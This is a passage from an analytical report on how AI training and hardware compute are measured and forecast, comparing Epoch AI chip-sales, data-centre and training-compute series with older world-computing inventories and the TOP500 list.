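| Interconnect bandwidth (speed of links between chips) | 30 | 19% |

Over two decades, memory bandwidth fell behind arithmetic speed by a factor of 600, and interconnect bandwidth by a factor of 2,000. A forecaster who used either as a proxy for peak FLOP/s would have underestimated it by about three orders of magnitude.

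The gap also means that peak arithmetic speed overstates what a chip can do on some tasks. For example, a hypothetical chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and read 4 trillion bytes per second from memory. To generate one token for a single user, it has to read all of a language model's parameters, and it performs about two operations with each. At one byte per parameter, the chip can do only 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of its peak. Doubling its arithmetic speed would not make the answer arrive any sooner. In training, the chip uses each parameter it reads on many tokens at once, so it comes much closer to its peak.

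Chip designers are trying to narrow the gap. The newest high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection between memory and processor. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chips, finds that memory still limits language models more than arithmetic does, and predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding FLOP/s. If so, a FLOP/s series could become a poorer guide to how much text AI systems can produce but remain a reasonable guide to training.

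### AI chips and spending

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Unlike Koh and Magee's records, this measure averages over what customers buy each quarter, so it rises when buyers switch to a better chip, not when the manufacturer announces one. The growth has come in jumps. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. One flat or very good year is therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown or an acceleration.

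Price-performance alone cannot show how much computing power people buy, because

compute bought = price-performance × spending.

Growth in price-performance multiplies with growth in spending. If price-performance grows 49% in a year and spending doubles, buyers get about three times as much computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If price-performance grew 49% a year over that period, spending on the chips must have grown by roughly 70% a year (2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, price-performance then accounts for less than half of the growth in computing power sold.

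Price-performance accounts for even less of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, although the estimates cover different periods. Using price-performance as a proxy for training compute would have predicted a 3.3-fold increase over three years instead of 125-fold, an underestimate by a factor of about 38.

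Price-performance would also have been useless for predicting the AI boom. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Price-performance barely changed, so nearly all of that growth came from higher spending.

The series is more useful to a forecaster who already has a good estimate of spending, for example from a company's announced budget. If the budget stays the same and price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, the company can buy about 3.3 times as much computing power in three years as it can now. Without a limit on spending, price-performance sets no upper limit on AI compute. Spending and price-performance also affect each other, since cheaper computing can attract more spending, and a sudden rise in spending can cause shortages that raise prices.

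## Direct measurements of AI compute

To forecast AI compute, researchers need a figure for spending if they start from price-performance, or AI's share of the total if they start from a world inventory of computing. They now avoid needing either figure by counting AI compute directly. They estimate the training compute of individual models, convert sales of AI chips into computing power, and list the supercomputers and data centres where the chips run.

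### Training compute, model by model

Epoch AI's database of models goes back to 1950. The statistics website Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI classes 1,102 of them as notable, for reasons such as record performance or wide use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers rarely publish training compute, so Epoch AI usually estimates it with one of the formulas given earlier: 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data, or chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

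The 6 in the first formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the active ones.

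Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to try both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of roughly 40%. At 16-bit precision an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, half its 8-bit speed, so the second formula gives

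30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second result is 16% higher, perhaps because the chip-hours include some work outside the main run. An error of that size matters little in a series that grows fivefold a year. But few developers of leading models disclose this much, and estimates based on guesses about the number of parameters or chips can be wrong by much more.

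Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It defines frontier models as those among the five largest by training compute when they came out. For all notable models since 2010, Our World in Data puts growth at about 4.3-fold a year.

About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so the recent trend is hard to determine. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 and used 1.9 times as much compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied the record by 6.5 over that period. Either the largest runs have been growing more slowly than the trend, or some larger ones are among the models without a figure.

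### Chip sales

Company accounts allow an estimate that doesn't depend on what developers disclose about their models. In outline,

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price

H100-equivalents = chips sold × (8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100).

Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales by quarter and type of chip from 2022 onwards. It uses Nvidia's financial quarters for Nvidia's chips and Broadcom's for TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google. For the last quarter of 2023, it estimates that Nvidia sold a total of about 422,000 H100s and closely related H200s. At the assumed price of $25,000 each, they cost about $10.6 billion. If the average price had been $30,000, the same revenue would correspond to about 352,000 chips, just below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 356,000 to 501,000.

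Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them without converting to H100-equivalents can miss much of the growth. An A100, the previous generation of Nvidia chip, counts as 0.32 of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, but that their combined computing power was 5.8 times as high, because most buyers had switched from the A100 to the H100. For TPUs, Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

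The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates varies by company. Its interval for Nvidia's main chips in late 2023 is within about 20% of the central estimate, but for one type of Google TPU in the third quarter of 2024 it runs from 40% below to 49% above. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the Chinese company Huawei and warns against taking its Huawei intervals literally. It also lists 100,000 units of Huawei's main chip for each of the first three quarters of 2024, so those rows can't show a change during that time. It calls its figures for Amazon's first generation of AI chips "more speculative" and gives no interval. These weaknesses have a limited effect on the world total because Nvidia chips make up over 60% of it.

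Summing the table's rows can give a misleading growth rate, because the rows for Huawei, Amazon and AMD start only in 2024. The sum rises 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but the total for Nvidia's chips and the TPUs, which the table covers in both quarters, rises only 30%.

The trend is clearer over longer periods. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 that Epoch AI estimates at roughly sixfold. One large supplier can change this rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, partly attribute the recent growth to Broadcom's doubling in a single quarter.

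Sales are a good measure of how much computing power reaches the market, but a chip can sit unused for months until a building and a power supply are ready. Sales figures also don't show whether the buyer will use the chip to train models or to run them.

### Lists of supercomputers and data centres

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, news and existing compilations, including the TOP500 list of the fastest conventional supercomputers. They found just over 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to sit on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. This threshold rises as the leader gets faster, which excludes small systems that would have qualified a few years earlier.

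They estimate from chip production and sales that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a world total taken directly from it would be five to ten times too low. The list covers frontier training better, with about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It covers TPUs poorly because Google publicises little about where it installs them.

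The missing systems seem to have distorted the geographical shares only slightly. Pilz and colleagues attribute 75% of the listed performance to the United States and 15% to China. Bogaart and colleagues report a later Epoch AI estimate that, since 2022, 72% of chips have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Growth rates are harder to check, and they depend on which systems the researchers follow. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, and found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 2.7. The performance of the single fastest system grew much more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was about 58 times as fast as Summit, the leader in January 2019. Summit was far above the later trend, as were several other large systems from 2017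 and 2018. Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether those machines were exceptional or whether they missed similar ones.

(One of their footnotes gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would make Colossus less than six times as fast. The exponent should be 18. Summit had 27,648 V100 chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s each.)

Epoch AI now maintains this list under the name GPU Clusters. It has also built a second list, of the largest data centres, using satellite images and building permits to track their construction, power use and computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site then was a Google data centre in Nebraska, with the capacity of about 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million.

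That is faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. They extended their trend to June 2030 and forecast a leading system with 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that forecast implies about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in November 2026. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.5 × 10²¹, so even a trend based on direct measurements of AI hardware was too low by a factor of two within two years of its last data.

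The data-centre list has an advantage over every general series described so far because it includes sites that aren't yet operating. Epoch AI finds that companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, and it already lists Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A slowdown in construction could therefore show up in permits and satellite images well before it affected training compute. However, planned dates can slip, and a finished building may still be waiting for chips.

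Adding up every row in the list's published table would count some capacity more than once, because the table has a separate row for each date at which a site's capacity was assessed. It also contains an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's site in Omaha.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Researchers can use these records to split the growth in training compute into its causes. Pilz and colleagues find that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips generally, which improved 1.38-fold a year at 16-bit precision, probably because the owners of the largest systems buy the best chips available.

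Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models with known training times and found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). The table compares the three factors with fivefold growth in training compute. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale so they add up.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the total |
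|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6 | 29% |
| Better chips | 1.6 | 29% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| Unexplained | 1.4 | 21% |
| Training compute | 5 | 100% |

The unexplained part may be mostly error. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the unexplained part would shrink to a factor of about 1.1. The trends also cover different periods, and the supercomputer trend includes government machines, which grew more slowly than company machines. Lower precision could account for some of the rest. Pilz and colleagues measured every system at 16 bits, but some developers have moved part of their training to 8 bits, where the same chips perform about twice as many operations per second.

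Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But if training time grows 1.4-fold a year and compute grows fivefold, longer runs account for only a fifth of the growth. Training time would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to account for a third. The earlier starting year may explain part of the difference.

Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth forever, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to the methods and chips available at the start. A rival who starts later with better ones can finish first or get a better model for the same money. Epoch AI calculates that, with algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, it makes little sense to train for more than about nine months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to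 September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster. None of the general series could have revealed this limit, because they don't record how long models are trained.

### Why the published growth rates differ

The first widely quoted growth rate for AI compute was much higher than today's. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They reported a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues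 found a doubling time of about six months since 2010.

That change came from both new data and a different time period. Sevilla and colleagues had many more models, and their series continued for four years after AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's series covered the years in which researchers made a one-time move from a couple of graphics cards to hundreds of specialised chips, and it ended with an unusually large run, AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that run at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, nearly nine years later, used almost 6,000 times as much. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about a three billion-fold increase, so extending OpenAI's trend would have given a figure half a million times too high.

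The six-month estimate has held up far better. With more than four further years of data, the estimated growth for all notable models is 4.3-fold a year, equivalent to doubling every 5.7 months. Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models is slightly shorter because it covers a narrower group over a shorter period, so it isn't evidence that growth has accelerated.

Two more recent estimates cover different quantities and periods. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, based on all existing capacity since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. In October Juniewicz and You gave a doubling time of nine months for newly sold capacity since 2024. The difference between the two figures therefore does not by itself show that growth slowed by about a quarter in under a year.

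| Published | Quantity | Period | Doubling time (months) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012–17 | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | Training compute, notable models | 2010–22 | about 6 | about 4× |
| 2025, Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–25 | 9 | 2.5× |
| January 2026, Epoch AI | All AI computing capacity | since 2022 | 7 | 3.3× |
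| 2026, Epoch AI | Largest data centre | since August 2024 | 7 | 3.3× |
| October 2026, Juniewicz and You | AI computing capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 | 2.5× |
| November 2026, Epoch AI | Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 | 5× |
| December 2026, Our World in Data | Training compute, notable models | since 2010 | 5.7 | 4.3× |

Total capacity is probably growing a little more slowly than it was, though. After a surge in sales, capacity grows faster than sales for a while, and then its growth rate falls towards that of sales. Suppose the world's capacity was 1 unit at the start of 2025. It tripled that year, so sales must have added 2 units. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, they add 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. Total capacity rises from 3 units to 8 and then 20.5, growing 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. This is consistent with an estimate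 by Epoch AI's Jason Li, who puts recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026).

Sales growth slowed sharply after 2023, but the change in the headline doubling time from seven to nine months doesn't show a further slowdown during 2026.

### Anthropic's correction

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its models' training compute. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

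In an earlier correction of this kind, Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

One outside estimator explained how the error could arise. In the forum thread that opens with backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov describes an earlier guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After Kaplan's article, Nesov considered 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each more likely. With the first formula,

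6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The result fell by a factor of four, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. The parameter count enters the calculation twice, because the estimator also uses it to guess the number of tokens. Nesov had derived the model's size partly from the price Anthropic charges to run it, which requires further assumptions about profit margins and utilisation.

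Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but not all, and Nesov thinks the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

The correction affects levels much more than long-run growth. Suppose outsiders had overestimated the compute of every recent frontier model threefold but had estimated the 2020 models correctly. Over six years, true growth would then be about 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is still within Epoch AI's interval. Over the last two years, the same error would reduce growth from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year. The seven models with the highest estimates in Epoch AI's database all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so an error confined to Anthropic's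 models would not change the record.

Training any one model uses only a small share of a company's computing. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which costs $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The run would cost less than half a percent of that annual spending. Most of the remainder must go to experiments, other training and running models for customers, so a forecaster can't safely infer a company's computing capacity from the training compute of its models, or their training compute from its capacity.

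### Reinforcement learning and running models

The formula of six operations per parameter for each token fits pretraining, in which a model reads existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes its own attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains the model on some of these attempts and discards others. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer kept. Developers seldom publish these figures. They also seldom disclose the chip-hours, which would let estimates based on chips and training time cover reinforcement learning.

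OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish another direct measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's curve in November 2026, and Kaplan released Anthropic's in reply. The curves help compare models but can't replace a record of compute, because a better algorithm can lower the loss without any extra FLOP and reinforcement learning doesn't affect it.

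The largest gap is in inference, the running of finished models. Chip sales data include inference hardware but count it in FLOP/s, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can produce text. Suppose a new chip has twice the arithmetic speed and four times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. If memory bandwidth limits both chips, the new one produces text four times as fast, but it counts as only two of the old chips in a series measured in H100-equivalents.

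Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes it as a comparison of AI hardware based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li combined the index with the chip-sales data to estimate the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. The estimate grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the index is right, using FLOP/s as a proxy for that capacity would have underestimated one year's growth by a factor of 1.8. At the same rates, the error would exceed a factor of three after two years.

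The faster rate may not last, because part of it comes from chip designers shifting the balance towards memory, which they can't keep doing indefinitely. The rate also applies only to the work of agents, which keep long records of what they have read and done. Those records take up a lot of memory, so the improvement for short answers could be different. For training, FLOP/s is still the more suitable measure.

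Installed capacity is also different from actual use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which gives companies good reason to keep their chips busy. Installed capacity is therefore likely to be a closer guide to actual use for AI chips than for the general-purpose computers in Hilbert and López's inventory, where people used less than a tenth of the capacity.

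## Testing the general computing series against AI compute

Forecasters used Hilbert and López's inventory years before anyone counted AI chips directly. The inventory ended in 2007, so forecasters had to extend it themselves, and their estimates differed by up to three orders of magnitude.

### Naik's extrapolation

In February 2014, Vipul Naik compiled notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Using the inventory, he estimated that the world's computers could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s at full capacity and actually performed a hundredth of that. He called the figure for actual use a guesstimate, and the notes include a warning that nobody had independently vetted them.

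The range may be high partly because Naik misread the inventory. Naik describes its 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second for general-purpose computers as work that people carried out in 2007, but the figure is installed capacity, and Hilbert and López estimate that people used less than a tenth of it. Treating installed capacity as use and then scaling up to full capacity counts the idle time twice.

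In the inventory, application-specific computers, which include GPUs, had a capacity of about 1.9 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007. If that capacity had kept growing at 86% a year, it would have reached 1.5 × 10²² in 2014, near the bottom of Naik's range.

Naik noted that running everything at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy. The most efficient supercomputer of 2013 performed 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt, according to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues. At that efficiency, running 10²² FLOP/s continuously would use about 19,500 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 20 times Naik's estimate for all computing. Most computers are idle most of the time, so this doesn't rule out an installed capacity of 10²² FLOP/s. But a capacity of 10²⁴ FLOP/s would have used that much energy even if the machines had been idle 99% of the time and drawn no power while idle.

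### The cost check

In early 2016 AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* rejected Naik's range because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest hardware AI Impacts knew of was GPUs, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 per year if hardware lasts three years. Maintaining 10²² FLOP/s would then cost $10 trillion a year, or 13% of world output, and 10²⁴ would cost 13 times world output.

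AI Impacts then made its own estimate from spending:

capacity = yearly spending on hardware ÷ price per FLOP/s × lifetime in years.

AI Impacts put spending in 2015 at between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion. The range is wide because the market figures disagreed. Statista, for example, gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. After some adjustments, AI Impacts arrived at a range of 7.5 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It then raised the lower end to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the capacity Hilbert and López had counted for 2007, because capacity was unlikely to have shrunk since then.

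These figures imply that the world's computing capacity had grown by 0% to 25% a year since 2007, compared with 61% and 86% a year before then for the two classes of computer. AI Impacts found such a large slowdown surprising. It suggested that hardware prices were falling more slowly or that spending had dropped, but was unsure which.

Part of the slowdown probably comes from inconsistent prices. AI Impacts valued 2007 computers at half a cent per MIPS, and its 2015 price works out at 0.3 cents per million FLOP/s. Since it treated the two units as equal, its prices fell by only 40% in eight years. If price-performance had grown 39% a year, as Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs over roughly that period, prices would have fallen by 93%. Either the 2007 hardware was worth far more than AI Impacts assumed, which would cast doubt on the inventory's total, or the 2015 spending bought far more computing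 than it estimated.

AI Impacts now warns at the top of the page that the estimate is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The cost argument against the top of Naik's range holds up better, because even if the price used were ten times too high, the hardware would still cost more than the world's entire output.

How much these errors matter depends on what the estimates are used for. AI Impacts wanted to know how many human-like minds the world's hardware could run. Using its median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a human brain, it got 200 to 1,500, whereas Naik's range would give 10,000 to a million. But the brain estimates ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so a better estimate of the world's computing capacity would hardly have narrowed the answer.

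### The 2023 estimate

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs. For GPUs, the calculation is

capacity = sum over years of (spending on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × fraction still working).

The central estimate is 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹. TPUs make up less than 1% of the central estimate. The spending figures come from market reports whose methods are behind paywalls, and AI Impacts calls its assumptions about how long GPUs last "highly speculative". In December 2024 it added a warning that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that the figures probably describe the maximum.

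The estimate is also a poor measure of AI compute. It probably includes the graphics processors built into ordinary phones and laptops, which people seldom use for AI. It counts GPUs at 32-bit precision but TPUs at 16-bit precision. AI chips are much faster at 16 bits, so the estimate understates how much training compute the GPUs in AI data centres can provide.

A reader's comment on the older AI Impacts page allows a crude comparison with AI Impacts' estimate for 2023. The reader multiplied 4 billion personal computers by a few trillion FLOP/s each, but wrote the speed as 3 × 10⁹ instead of 3 × 10¹², which made the total a thousand times too low. The corrected total for late 2021 is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, three times that estimate.

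### Comparing levels

The next table extends both parts of the 2007 inventory at their long-run growth rates and compares them with later estimates. The 2025 figure multiplies the H100's 8-bit speed by Epoch AI's estimate of the AI chips manufacturers had sold by the end of that year, equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

| Year | General-purpose, at 61% a year (instructions per second) | Application-specific, at 86% a year (instructions per second) | Later estimate (FLOP/s) |
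|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹, all computers |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²¹, GPUs and TPUs |
| 2025 | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²², AI chips |

The application-specific series is about a thousand times too high in 2023, even though it includes graphics processors and so should be the better match. It also fails the cost check as early as 2015, when the capacity it implies would have cost $27 trillion a year at AI Impacts' prices, a third of world output. If price-performance grew 39% a year, spending would have to grow by about a third every year, or tenfold in eight years, for capacity to grow 86% a year.

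Most of the error comes from extending 86% growth for 16 years, but some comes from the starting level. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, GPU price-performance rose about 64-fold between 2007 and 2023, yet AI Impacts' estimate for 2023 is only 21 times the application-specific capacity of 2007. Unless spending on GPUs fell by two-thirds, the 2007 capacity figure is too high to compare with FLOP/s estimates.

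The general-purpose series seems to fit much better. It falls within AI Impacts' range for 2015, is about three times the estimate for 2023, and is within 15% of the figure for AI chips in 2025. Nordhaus's conversion of roughly three instructions to one FLOP would make the 2023 match almost exact.

This agreement is luck. The general-purpose series leaves out graphics processors, which make up nearly all of the 2023 estimate. The units also differ, because the inventory counts instructions, while the later figures are peak FLOP/s at 32 bits for 2023 and 8 bits for 2025. Counting the 2025 AI chips at 16 bits instead of 8 would halve their total. In effect, the series started about 30 times too low because it left out application-specific machines, then grew too fast for long enough to catch up. At the same rates it will soon be wrong again, since the world's AI computing capacity has recently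 grown about 2.6-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold for the series.

### Comparing growth

Growth rates are less sensitive to units, but here the gap is far too large for units to explain.

| Series | Yearly growth factor | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing, 1986–2007 | 1.61 | 17 |
| Application-specific computing, 1986–2007 | 1.86 | 41 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–25 | 2.5 | 240 |
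| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 15,600 |

If the training compute of the largest AI models had grown from its 2020 level at the inventory's growth rates, it would have been lower in 2026 than it actually was, by a factor of about 380 at the faster rate and 900 at the slower one.

Spending is the largest cause. Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, from about $200 million for Summit to $7 billion for Colossus. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for 70% of the growth in their performance. A few companies can increase their spending this fast because they start from a small part of the world's computing budget. At that rate, spending rises 47-fold in six years. World spending on computing could not have grown that much, since 47 times even the lowest of AI Impacts' figures for 2015 is $14 trillion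 a year.

Developers also concentrated more chips in single training runs and ran them for longer. A world inventory adds up all machines, so moving chips from many small projects into one large one leaves the total unchanged. Summit had about 28,000 AI chips and Colossus had 200,000. AI Impacts calculated that Google's language model PaLM, which took 64 days to train, used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity as estimated for early 2023, so training runs could have grown thousands of times larger with no growth in the total.

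Specialised hardware contributed the rest. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so designers could build chips that do many of these multiplications at once, using low-precision numbers. Pilz and colleagues find that the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year at 16-bit precision, but about threefold when each machine was counted at the fastest precision it supports. A MIPS series does not capture the gain from lower precision.

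### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 is a general computing series that, unlike the inventory, is still updated. Its organisers have ranked the world's 500 fastest conventional supercomputers twice a year since 1993 using High Performance Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a large set of linear equations.

Naik's notes put the fastest machine of their time, China's Tianhe-2, at 34 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). It had first topped the list in June 2013. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the leader of June 2026, China's LineShine, at 2,198 petaflop/s. That is a 65-fold rise in 13 years, or 38% a year. Over the longer period from 1994 to 2023, Pilz and colleagues cite a rate of 45% a year for the top machine. (Their footnote also gives the yearly factor as 2.35, but the formula beside it yields 1.45. The wrong figure would suggest that the TOP500 had nearly kept up with AI supercomputers.)

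The combined performance of all 500 machines has grown at a similar rate. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* gives a total of 8.21 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) in June 2024, and 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports 19.57 in November 2026. That is growth of about 43% a year, while the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Growth has also been uneven. The total rose 25% in the half-year to June 2026, with LineShine alone accounting for nearly 60% of the net increase, and then only 4.4% by November.

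#### The wrong test for AI

Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare Eagle, a Microsoft cluster of H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Their Linpack scores are close, at 561 and 442 petaflop/s, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast on 8-bit numbers.

The organisers also publish results for a mixed-precision test, which reaches the same accuracy as Linpack while doing much of the work with lower-precision numbers. LineShine, which has no GPUs or other accelerators, ranks first on Linpack but fourth on this test, where it scores 3.6 times its Linpack score. A SoftBank cluster of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, ranked 21st on Linpack, scores 24 times its Linpack score on the mixed-precision test. Because this ratio differs so much between machines, no single factor can convert the list's total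 into AI compute. The average ratio will also keep changing as AI chips replace older hardware.

#### The missing clusters

Owners decide whether to enter their machines, and most companies with large AI clusters don't. Pilz and colleagues explain that running the test takes time a company could use to train or serve models, and publishing the result would reveal to competitors how much hardware it has. Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois doesn't enter its machines either, according to The Next Platform (2025). LineShine therefore appeared in 2026 because it had been built and its owner chose to enter it.

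Eagle's performance gives a rough idea of how much AI compute the list leaves out. Its 8-bit speed equals that of about 14,700 H100s. If all 500 machines had Eagle's ratio of 8-bit to Linpack performance, the whole November 2026 list would amount to about 510,000 H100-equivalents. That is a third of the capacity of one site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and less than 3% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The list's true total is probably lower, because many of the machines have no accelerators.

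The TOP500 list used to be a much better guide to the largest AI machines. In Pilz and colleagues' table of leading AI supercomputers, government machines held first place until at least June 2023, and two of the three, Summit and Frontier, had also topped the TOP500. By March 2025, the largest public-sector machine, El Capitan, had only 22% of the performance of Colossus, and companies' share of the AI supercomputer capacity in the dataset had risen to 80%, from about 40% in 2019. A forecaster comparing the list with AI machines in 2022 would have found a good match shortly before the two diverged.

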